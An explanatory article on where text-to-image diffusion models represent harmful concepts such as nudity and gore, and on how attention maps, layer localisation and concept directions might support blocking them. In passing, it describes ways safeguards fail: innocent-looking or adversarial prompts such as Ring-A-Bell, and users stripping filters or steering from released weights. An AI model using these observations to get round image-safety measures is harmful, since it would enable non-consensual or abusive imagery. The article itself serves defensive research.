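# How diffusion models represent visual concepts, and whether that helps to block harmful images

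## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what a safety intervention must do

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, a family of models first released in 2022, and the later FLUX models.

Such models can produce sexual, violent and other harmful images because their training data contain them. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined this in Stable Diffusion, which was trained on more than 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs from the web. Of the 100 images in that dataset closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity. Given that phrase as a prompt, which doesn't mention nudity, the model produced nude images more than 75% of the time, compared with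 an average of 35% across 50 countries.

Developers can limit harmful images by cleaning the training data, screening prompts, or running a classifier over each finished image. Researchers also look inside the network for the parts, directions and features that represent a concept such as nudity or blood, and then try to detect or suppress the concept there. We call anything inside the model that can be used to detect or suppress a concept a handle. How well a handle can work depends on how the model generates an image.

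### From prompt to picture

A separate network called the text encoder first turns each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, using more than 400 million pairs.

Denoising every pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved denoising into a compressed space. An encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Generation starts with noise in this smaller grid. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.

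During training, the developers take the latent z₀ of a real picture and mix it with random noise ε:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ says how much of the picture survives at timestep t. It falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. The network receives zₜ, the timestep and the prompt, and training minimises the squared error between the true noise ε and the network's estimate of it, ε̂. Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise, and each denoising step removes part of the estimated noise. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, a systematic review, give a typical update:

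zₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (zₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) + σₜη

Here αₜ is the share of signal that remains after a single noising step, and the last term adds a little fresh noise. Generation usually takes about 50 denoising steps, and the decoder then produces the image in a single pass. An intervention can therefore act at any of these steps before the image exists.

One more ingredient ties the picture to the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to work both with and without a condition, by dropping the condition at random during training. At generation time the sampler combines both estimates:

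ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅)]

The symbol c stands for the prompt, ∅ for an empty prompt, and s for the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as (1 + w) · ε̂(zₜ, c) − w · ε̂(zₜ, ∅), so s equals 1 + w.) *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that the prompt has no effect at a scale of 0, that a scale of 1 gives the ordinary conditional model, and that a higher scale also pushes the image away from what the model would draw without a prompt. If one number in the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then at a scale of 7.5 the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

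Each denoising step normally needs two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and a safety intervention can change either or both. Guidance magnifies whatever the prompt contributes, including any trace of an unwanted concept that remains in the estimate made with the prompt.

### Two designs for the denoising network

Stable Diffusion 1 and its larger successor SDXL use a U-Net. This network shrinks the image representation in stages to a narrow middle, the bottleneck, and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which compute

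Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each image position supplies a query (a row of Q), and each prompt token supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The match between query and key determines how much of that token's value the position receives. Here d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The text vectors themselves are the same in every layer.

In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued that a fixed text representation is not ideal. Their model, Stable Diffusion 3, uses separate weights for text and image but updates both representations from layer to layer. Its network is a diffusion transformer (DiT), which cuts the latent into 2-by-2 patches, treats each patch as a token, and puts text and image tokens into one sequence so that every token can draw on every other. *Seg4Diff* (2025)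 distinguishes four kinds of interaction inside this joint attention: image to image, image to text, text to image, and text to text. A coarse summary vector of the whole prompt also adjusts the layers, together with the timestep.

Stable Diffusion 3 also replaces the noising schedule with a straight line between picture and noise, zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε, and trains the network to estimate the velocity, ε − z₀. Esser and colleagues show that this objective is a reweighted form of noise prediction, so we can still call the model a diffusion model.

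Blocking a concept is easier in a U-Net, because the text affects the image only through known layers and in one direction. In a joint-attention model, the text tokens also take in information from the image and pass it back, so the text's influence can't be isolated in one type of layer.

Most leading open models now have the newer design. *TIDE* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image as diffusion transformers, and *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes modern generators as using joint attention. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of concept suppression, wrongly calls FLUX "attention-free". FLUX lacks separate cross-attention layers, but it is a transformer with joint attention.

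| Model | Denoising network | How the prompt reaches the image |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 (2022) | U-Net | Cross-attention |
| SDXL (2023) | Larger U-Net | Cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 (2024) | Diffusion transformer | Joint attention |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | Diffusion transformer | Joint attention |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Diffusion transformer | Joint attention |
| OpenAI's GPT-Image models, Google's Nano Banana 2 | Closed to outside inspection | Closed to outside inspection |

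The last row covers billions of images a week. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion a week with the company's tools. In September, Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared two companies' models on four tests, and neither won them all. These generators may not be diffusion models. OpenAI described the one it built into GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Outsiders cannot inspect its successors to check whether they work the same way. Some open models also combine image understanding and image generation in one transformer, but Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) left these out of *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* because they knew of no studies of how such models work internally.

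### Activations and concept directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer, one image position and one denoising step. It differs from the latent, which is what the network denoises, but Lakhani and colleagues warn that the literature uses "latent space" for both. A layer that works on a 16 by 16 grid produces 256 activations per step and 12,800 over 50 steps, or twice that with guidance.

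Much of the research is based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If v is the direction for "blood" and h is an activation, then h · v should indicate how strongly blood is present, and replacing h with h + αv should add blood when α is positive and reduce it when α is negative. Steering means changing activations this way during generation without changing the model's weights. A more elaborate version uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions.

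The evidence for this picture is partial. *SAEmnesia* (2025) cites several studies that found meaningful directions in U-Net bottlenecks, but adds that such findings generally did not lead to targeted interventions. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that concept erasure (any change meant to stop a model from generating a chosen concept) assumes that concepts are at least partly separable inside the model. In their example of how this assumption can fail, trying to erase the English Springer Spaniel may suppress dogs in general.

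### Three kinds of harm

Some harms are visible in the image itself, usually gore or nudity, and most experiments concern these. They give a detector or a concept direction a definite visual target, although people disagree about what counts as harmful. Schramowski and colleagues point out that nudity in an oil painting may be fine for an adult artist but a problem for a child.

Other harmful images combine concepts that are harmless alone. Pictures of a named politician are acceptable, and nude figures are acceptable in many settings, but a nude picture of that politician is not. Xie and colleagues give the example of "boys" and "beer". An intervention must block the combination while still letting the model depict each concept separately, and the available evidence suggests that this is hard.

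*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) used harmless material to test whether a model can lose one combination of concepts and keep the rest. It applied nine concept erasure methods to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each time targeting one object in one style, such as dogs in a cartoon style. ESD blocked the target in 91% of images, but afterwards the model correctly produced only 5% of images of other objects in that style and 15% of images of that object in other styles. With SalUn, those two figures were 62% and 71%, but it blocked the target in just 42% of images. Nudity may be easier or harder to separate from a person than a drawing style is from a dog, but these results give no reason for optimism.

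The third kind depends on facts outside the picture, such as whether the person shown agreed to it or whether someone owns the character or design. Two nude pictures can be identical even though one subject consented and the other did not. The activations behind them could be identical too, so no handle could tell them apart. A developer can only use a cruder rule, such as refusing all nudity or all likenesses of real people, which also blocks legitimate pictures.

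Standard detectors exclude this kind of harm by design. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) starts from a legal definition of offending material that includes breaches of law, indecent or menacing content, and breaches of rights such as privacy and copyright. Its detector, Q16, covers only indecent or menacing content.

### What an intervention has to achieve

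If a company runs an image model on its own servers, it can put filters before and after the model, and users cannot remove them. Once it releases the weights, whoever runs the model decides which filters stay. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, a classifier that withholds finished images it flags as unsafe. In 2022 Schramowski and colleagues tested the image generator on Lexica, a public website, with examples they knew the checker would withhold. The site produced the images, apparently without restriction.

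This is the main practical reason to look for protection inside the model. But steering is extra code that runs alongside the network, and a user with the weights can delete it as easily as a filter. Only a change to the weights is included in every copy of the model, and that user can still undo it with further training. Steering and internal detection are therefore most useful to an operator who controls the system and wants better tools than a filter.

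Every method can be judged on durability and precision. Durability is how far the target concept stays suppressed when users try new wording, or when someone probes the model's internals or trains it further. Precision is how far the intervention affects only the target concept. A model that returns grey noise for every prompt blocks all nudity durably but has no precision. Neither measure means much without the share of target images that the intervention blocks.

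### How researchers measure the results

The usual prompt set for harmful content is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), from the *Safe Latent Diffusion* paper. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues collected them from Lexica by searching for pictures that matched 26 keywords and phrases. Because they searched by image content, the prompts' wording is often innocent, and an automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards still produced inappropriate images 39% of the time, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

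Those percentages come from two detectors, and an image counted as inappropriate if either flagged it. One of them, NudeNet, detects nudity. The original I2P protocol counts only exposed genitalia, so a study that also counts breasts or buttocks will report a higher figure for the same images.

Q16 covers a wider range of content. Its developers adapted CLIP using photographs that people had rated from morally bad to morally good, and it reached 96% accuracy on held-out photographs from the same set. It is less reliable on generated images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the combined detectors' false alarm rate is roughly equal to the 9% they measured with their own method at its strongest setting. A method that lowers the I2P score to about 9% may therefore have removed nearly all the inappropriate content, and differences below that level are weak evidence that one method works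 better than another.

UnlearnCanvas measures precision more directly. Zhang and colleagues took 400 photographs of 20 kinds of object, rendered each in 60 artistic styles, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on the result. They use 50 of the styles for testing. After a method has erased one style or object, a classifier labels the new images, and three scores follow:

- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from prompts for the target that the classifier no longer recognises as the target.
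- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the classifier's accuracy on other concepts of the same kind, for example the remaining styles after the erasure of Cubism.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is its accuracy on concepts of the other kind, in this example the objects.

UA alone can mislead. When the target was a style, ESD and a method called UCE both had a UA of about 98%, but ESD kept an IRA of 81% and a CRA of 94%, while UCE kept only 60% and 48%. UA also doesn't measure what the model draws instead. After ESD erased an object, the classifier often labelled the results "Sea" or "Trees", because they contained no clear object and looked like waves or foliage. None of the objects or styles is harmful, so a good score is only indirect evidence of how well a method would erase nudity or gore.

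Two further measures describe general image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes a set of generated images and a set of reference images through a standard vision network and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting vectors:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. Because FID averages over thousands of images, it can miss serious damage to one rare concept. It can also rise when people see no loss of quality. Under the strongest setting in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, FID rose from 14.4 to 18.8, yet about 64% of users rated the altered images as equal or better in quality. The CLIP score uses CLIP to measure how closely an image matches its prompt. A higher score is better, although some papers report a distance, where lower is better. Q16 and the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1 are also based on CLIP, so the CLIP score and Q16 may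 share some blind spots with each other and with the model being tested.

Most of the published evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both released in 2022. The I2P baseline uses version 1.4, and UnlearnCanvas uses version 1.5. Lakhani and colleagues, who searched the literature up to March 2025, found that the vast majority of interpretability work concerned U-Nets. Results from these models apply most safely to other U-Nets with cross-attention. They remain hypotheses for FLUX or Qwen-Image until they are tested again on those models.

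## Finding where a concept enters the image

To suppress a concept inside a diffusion model, an engineer first has to choose where to intervene. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion has about 70 layers, and each one runs at every denoising step, so the engineer has many options. Researchers narrow the choice by reading the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each image position draws on each word. They also change one part of the network at a time and check whether the picture changes.

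### Turning attention weights into a map

The attention weights are the softmax part of the cross-attention formula:

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Suppose the prompt is "blood on snow", each word is one token, and queries and keys have four entries, so √d is 2. One image patch has the query (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Word | Key | Query · key | Score after dividing by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
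| blood | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| on | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| snow | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |

The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, here 23.80, so the weights add up to 1. This patch takes 84% of its text input from "blood". Repeating the calculation for every patch gives a heat map for "blood". Each layer has several heads, which run this calculation in parallel with their own queries, keys and values, so a single word has many maps at every denoising step.

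In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) showed that these weights help determine the layout of an image. They used Imagen, a Google model that also has a U-Net. Pixels showing a bear gave more weight to the word "bear", and the early denoising steps settled the structure of the image.

The team then generated a second image from an edited prompt, replacing its attention weights with those from the first image. When they changed "lemon cake" to another kind of cake, the composition stayed the same. Without the copied weights, the same random seed gave a completely different composition. Copying the weights at every step could preserve too much of the first image. When the team changed "bicycle" to "car", the model still drew a bicycle. They could also make a ball more or less fluffy by multiplying the weights of one word. These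 are individual examples, but they show that changing the weights changes the picture.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined the many maps into one per word. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges each grid of weights to the size of the image and adds the grids together:

D(x, y, w) = Σ M̃ₜ,ₗ,ₕ(x, y, w)

Here M̃ is the enlarged grid for word w, and the sum runs over all denoising steps t, layers l and heads h. The team turned the heat map into an outline by keeping only the pixels that reached a set fraction of the map's highest value.

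"What the DAAM: Interpreting Stable Diffusion Using Cross Attention" tested DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2.0, using 200 generated images in which the objects had been traced by hand. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by a method's outline and the hand-drawn one, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the objects. With a cut-off of 40%, DAAM scored 60.7 out of 100 on images from ordinary captions and 58.3 on images from captions with randomly swapped nouns. Marking the whole image as the object scored about 20. The best segmentation model trained without labelled outlines scored about 54, and CLIPSeg, which was trained with them, scored about 71.

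DAAM therefore locates objects fairly well. Human raters also judged its maps roughly "good" for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and closer to "fair" for numerals and adverbs. But the maps for descriptive adjectives spread far beyond the objects they described. When Tang and colleagues held the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole image changed. "Nude" and "bloody" are adjectives too, so suppressing such a word wherever it has attention weight may also alter the background.

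### What a word map misses

An attention weight measures how much of a word's value vector reaches a patch, but not what that vector contains or how large it is. In the example above, suppose the value vector for "blood" has length 0.5 and the one for "snow" has length 4. "Blood" then contributes 0.844 × 0.5 = 0.42 and "snow" contributes 0.114 × 4 = 0.46, although the map shows "blood" as dominant.

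Averaging over attention heads can also hide a concept. *SACE* (2026) measured attention to the word "nude" in an autoregressive image generator with 1,120 heads. The average weight was only 0.045, but it reached about 0.8 in a few specialised heads. Summing maps across denoising steps also hides how they change over time. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, kept DAAM's maps separate for each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the maps moved most in the early steps and changed little towards the end. They warn that viewers may mistake such maps for proof of causation.

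DAAM can only map words that are in the prompt, which is its most serious limitation for safety work. The phrase "japanese body" often made Stable Diffusion produce nudity, but it contains no word for nudity to map. A map for "body" would presumably cover the body whether or not it was clothed. Attackers can exploit this limitation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, point out that adversarial prompts often convey a harmful meaning through several ambiguous words that become risky only in combination.

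When a prompt doesn't specify a detail, the model has to determine it some other way. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where this happens. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label the gender, age or race of the person in each image. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from one layer's activations.

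The probes were generally more accurate after self-attention layers, where image positions exchange information, than after cross-attention layers. Probes for gender were most accurate near the middle of the U-Net.

A probe shows only that a layer contains the information, so Zaleska and colleagues also changed the activations at two to four of the best self-attention layers. Their measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.564 to 0.087, which is good evidence that these layers affect the outcome. DiffLens, a method that intervenes at the bottleneck instead, lowered the same measure to 0.046, so the self-attention layers aren't the only effective place to intervene.

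None of these experiments involved nudity or violence. If the model determines whether a person is clothed in a similar way, a word map may leave out the layers that matter most.

### Maps for diffusion transformers

Mapping a concept is harder in models with joint attention, such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. Their text tokens change from layer to layer, and adding a word to the prompt in order to map it would also change the image. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by adding separate concept tokens.

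A user chooses a few words, such as "dragon" and "sky". The text encoder turns each word into a vector, called a concept token, and the model processes these tokens through its layers using its existing text weights. At each layer, the concept tokens take in information from the image and from one another. The image and prompt tokens take in nothing from the concept tokens, so the picture doesn't change.

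ConceptAttention also uses a different quantity for its map. It compares the vectors that come out of the attention layer, instead of the attention weights:

map = softmax(oₓ · o꜀ᵀ)

Here oₓ holds the output vectors of the image patches, and o꜀ holds those of the concept tokens. The method averages the result over several layers. The softmax divides each patch's score among the listed concepts, so the score for "nude" depends partly on which other concepts are listed.

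Helbling and colleagues tested ConceptAttention on 4,276 real photographs, which they encoded and partly covered with noise before passing them through FLUX. It scored an mIoU of 71.0, compared with 59.9 for FLUX's own attention weights and 64.6 for DAAM on SDXL. The gap was wider on a second dataset, whose photographs could contain several kinds of object. There, ConceptAttention scored 51.4, compared with 27.0 for FLUX's attention weights and 11.0 for DAAM.

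The concepts don't have to appear in the prompt, so an engineer could map "blood" in an image whose prompt never mentions it. But the single-object tests supplied the correct object name for each photograph, so they measured whether the method could find an object known to be present. A safety detector must also decide whether the harmful content is there.

The published tests also provide little evidence about actions, which matter for blocking violent images. In *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026) note that earlier maps mainly targeted objects, and they extend the approach to motion in video models.

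ConceptAttention can't show which layers cause a concept to appear, since its added tokens have no effect on the image. That requires an intervention.

### Restoring one layer at a time

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted a test called causal tracing from research on language models. For a prompt such as "A dog in the style of Van Gogh", the test has three runs:

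1. In the clean run, Stable Diffusion generates the image normally.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
3. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted prompt but copy the activations of one layer from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns, that layer alone can restore it. The team judged each restored image by its CLIP score against the original caption. They repeated the test for every layer, and for objects, colours and actions as well as styles.

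Experiments that restored individual layers showed that knowledge was spread across the U-Net, and that different attributes depended on different layers. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back styles but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered only for actions. Most of the other cross-attention layers could not restore the image on their own, while several self-attention and convolutional layers could.

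The result for the text encoder was much simpler. Only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Van Gogh"), restored the image for all four attributes. The team checked this by editing the weights. Editing that layer removed styles and objects, but the same kind of edit to any of the other 11 self-attention layers failed.

In a further test, the team added noise to the vectors of the entire prompt. Restoring the activations of certain U-Net layers still brought the picture close to the original. With those activations in place, the model can produce the content with little help from the text. This suggests that a safeguard on the text encoder alone won't block every harmful image.

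The single point in the text encoder is also specific to some models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder, T5. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net could restore the image, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net had a strong effect.

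### Changing the prompt for a few layers

Since causal tracing had failed on the newer models, the 2024 team devised another test, LocoGen. In LocoGen, most cross-attention layers receive the original prompt, for example "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent layers receive a neutral version, "a house in the style of painting". If the Van Gogh style disappears from the image, those layers control it. The researchers try every group of adjacent layers and look for the smallest one that removes the style.

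The table below shows the cross-attention layer where each controlling group begins, with the group's size in brackets where the paper gives it clearly. "Facts" are things such as who currently holds an office.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 (2 layers) | 6 (2 layers) | 6 (2 layers) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 (3 layers) | 15 (5 layers) | 45 |
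| DeepFloyd | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |

This result is compatible with the 2023 finding that cross-attention layers mostly don't matter, because the two methods test different things. Causal tracing restores one layer while all the other cross-attention layers still receive the corrupted prompt, so it will miss a layer that works only together with its neighbours. LocoGen removes the concept from a group of these layers and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. That is closer to what a safety intervention does, so its results are probably the better guide to where to intervene.

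OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that its developers trained further on images from Midjourney, had the same controlling layers as the original. Basu and colleagues infer that the location of these layers depends more on a model's architecture than on the details of its training data. If so, an engineer could reuse a list of layers for other versions of the same model. That reuse may not extend further, because in DeepFloyd even two similar facts needed different lists. The controlling layers started at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the US president.

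Similar tests on diffusion transformers use a ranking to avoid trying every group of blocks. The ranking measures the contribution that a text token j makes to an image token i in one block:

C(i, j) = ‖Σₕ Aₕ(i, j) · vₕ(j) · Oₕ‖

For each head h, Aₕ(i, j) is the attention weight, vₕ(j) is the text token's value, and Oₕ is the matrix that converts the head's result into the block's output. The double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Because the formula includes the value, it avoids the mistake in the "blood on snow" example, where the attention weight was large but the contribution was small. Researchers average C over many images of a concept, rank the blocks, and give the top blocks a neutral prompt to see whether the concept disappears.

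This method has been applied to PixArt-α and SANA, two open diffusion transformers, and to FLUX, with six categories of concept: artistic styles, animals, places, celebrities, copyrighted characters and safety-related content. In PixArt-α, changing the prompt for four blocks was enough to localise about 80% of the artists' styles. In FLUX, knowledge of animals was spread across many blocks. PixArt-α still has separate cross-attention layers, so its result for styles may not hold for models with joint attention. Even within the same model, a short list of blocks may work well for one category and poorly for another.

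### Narrowing the search to attention heads

The heads in a layer or block don't all respond to the same words. FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks with 24 heads each, or 1,368 heads. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each head linked the image to the word "nude", using the 5% of image patches that gave the word most weight. Most heads scored close to zero, and the sensitive ones were mostly in blocks 6 to 27. The pattern was similar for harmless concepts. Across 1,500 prompts for 100 kinds of object, the top 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity.

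The team then set the attention to "nude" to zero in the most sensitive 5% of heads, about 68, which removed the nudity from their example image. Doing the same in the least sensitive 99% did not remove it, even though only about 14 heads could still attend to the word. This is evidence that a few heads control the concept when the prompt names it, but it comes from a handful of example images, and the method again starts from a known word.

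*AEGIS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a U-Net. Nudity and violence entered mainly through specific cross-attention layers, and each concept used a different small set of heads, so a list of heads for nudity would not work for violence. Part of this sparsity may come from the method, because *AEGIS* uses Lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. The zeroing experiment in FLUX doesn't have this weakness.

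### From where to what

Attention weights determine which words reach which patches. Another part of the layer determines what those words add to the image. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, separated the two:

Δz = A(z, c) · c · W_OV

Here z is the image representation, c holds the text vectors, and Δz is what one head adds to the image. A(z, c) contains the attention weights, which the query-key (QK) circuit computes. W_OV is the product of the value and output matrices, which researchers call the output-value (OV) circuit. The attention weights change at every denoising step, but W_OV stays fixed, so an engineer can analyse it directly from the model's weights.

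The team split each head's W_OV into simple components with a standard technique, singular value decomposition:

W_OV = Σᵢ σᵢ · uᵢ · vᵢᵀ

Each component detects one direction uᵢ in the text vectors and adds a corresponding direction vᵢ to the image, with strength σᵢ. To find the components for a concept, the researchers compare a prompt that includes it with one that doesn't:

scoreᵢ = σᵢ · (c_concept · uᵢ − c_base · uᵢ)

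If σᵢ is 3 and the two products are 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.2. The researchers rank the components of all heads by the size of this score and set the top ones to zero.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15–20% of components for nudity gave clothed figures or empty scenes. Removing more than 30% could damage image quality in general. The components for nudity were closest to words such as "nude", "naked" and "topless", which supports the method. But concepts weren't fully separate, since related styles such as Van Gogh's and Monet's shared some components.

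Nudity also behaved differently from style. When the team kept only the components for a style, the model drew stylistic patterns with no particular scene. When they kept only the components for nudity, it drew complete human figures in a setting. The same components appear to carry both the nudity and the person, so it may be hard to target nudity precisely.

Bae and colleagues also measured how much nudity remained after they removed the top 20% of components from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the I2P prompts, the share of images that NudeNet flagged fell from 25.0% to 4.2%. On one set of prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack designed to defeat concept removal, it fell from 97.9% to 41.1%. The OV circuit is therefore one route by which nudity enters the image, but the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which doesn't rely on locating the concept inside the network, did better on both sets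 of prompts, at 2.3% and 18.9%.

The method is also easier to apply to a U-Net, where every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors. With joint attention, an engineer would have to repeat the comparison for each block during generation.

### A shortlist of layers

Knowing where a concept enters the image gives a safety engineer a shortlist of places to work on. This might be three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers in SDXL, or about 70 of the 1,368 heads in FLUX.1-dev. The engineer can then fine-tune only those parts, or use their activations to train sparse autoencoders, which have also revealed specialised blocks. Both take less computation than working on the whole network, and changing fewer layers should leave more of the model's other abilities intact.

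The engineer needs a separate list of layers for each architecture and each harmful concept, and shouldn't rely only on tests that swap or silence a word. It makes sense to add the self-attention layers whose activations best distinguish harmful from harmless images generated from the same innocent prompt. The listed layers also carry ordinary content such as faces and clothing. Switching one off would damage harmless images, so the engineer still has to find which part of its activations represents the harm.

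## Extracting a single direction for a concept

After choosing a layer, an engineer can look for a single vector in its activations that represents the harmful concept. The simplest method is to compare activations from images that contain the concept with those from images that don't.

### Subtracting one average from another

The engineer averages the activations in each set and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

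This difference of means comes from research on language models. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), one early method took the difference between the activations for contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and a later one averaged over many examples to get a more robust vector.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an activation has three entries, which rise with blood, darkness and snow respectively.

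| Images | Two activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Street scenes with blood | (4, 1, 2), (6, 3, 0) | (5, 2, 1) |
| The same scenes without blood | (1, 1, 2), (1, 3, 0) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Night scenes with blood | (4, 5, 2), (6, 7, 0) | (5, 6, 1) |

Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0, 0), a direction for blood alone. But if all the bloody images are night scenes, the engineer subtracts the second average from the third and gets (4, 4, 0), which represents darkness as much as blood.

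This mistake harms both detection and steering. A night scene without blood, (1, 6, 1), has a dot product of 4 × 1 + 4 × 6 = 28 with the faulty direction. A daytime scene with blood, (5, 2, 1), also scores 28, so a detector can't tell them apart. Subtracting the faulty direction from the harmless night scene gives (−3, 2, 1), which brightens the scene and pushes the blood entry lower than in any of the examples.

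Engineers can reduce the problem by adding only the concept to each neutral prompt and generating each pair of images from the same random seed. This doesn't remove associations the model has learned. For example, if adding "nude" to a prompt also makes the model draw women more often, the direction will include gender.

### The U-Net's bottleneck

Much of the research on directions uses the activations at the bottleneck of the U-Net, which Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) named h-space in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. In one face model that produces 256 by 256 pixel images, the bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers per step, compared with 196,608 in the image.

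Kwon and colleagues trained a small network to produce a shift in h-space, instead of using a difference of means. They used CLIP to check that the picture changed in the same way as the text did from "face" to "smiling face", then tested four properties of these shifts.

| Claimed property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same shift works on different images | Find a shift that adds a smile to one face, then apply it to others | The other faces smiled too |
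| Effects are linear | Scale, reverse and add shifts | The smile changed gradually, even at negative strengths absent from training, and combined shifts had combined effects |
| Images stay realistic | Add a random vector as large as the smile shift | The images changed slightly but still looked real |
| Shifts are consistent across steps | Replace the separate shifts with one average for all the edited steps | Results were almost identical for attributes common in the training images |

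Making similar changes to the predicted noise instead of the bottleneck distorted the images, which is good evidence that the bottleneck is a better place to edit. But most of the results are example images, and each model generated one kind of subject, such as faces, dogs or churches. Kwon and colleagues left Stable Diffusion to future work.

The bottleneck also doesn't hold all the information about an image, because the U-Net's shortcuts carry some of it around the bottleneck. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, swapped the bottleneck activations of two images and found that features such as gender switched but the backgrounds stayed the same. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that their edits seldom changed the overall style or peripheral objects. A bottleneck direction may therefore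 work better for a nude central figure than for a body in the background.

### Searching with and without labels

Haas and colleagues compared several ways to find directions in h-space. In the supervised method, a classifier scored generated faces for attributes such as glasses or age. For each attribute, the team calculated the difference between the mean h-space activations of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images. Finding a smile direction this way took a few labelled examples, while the same calculation on the starting noise took more than 200.

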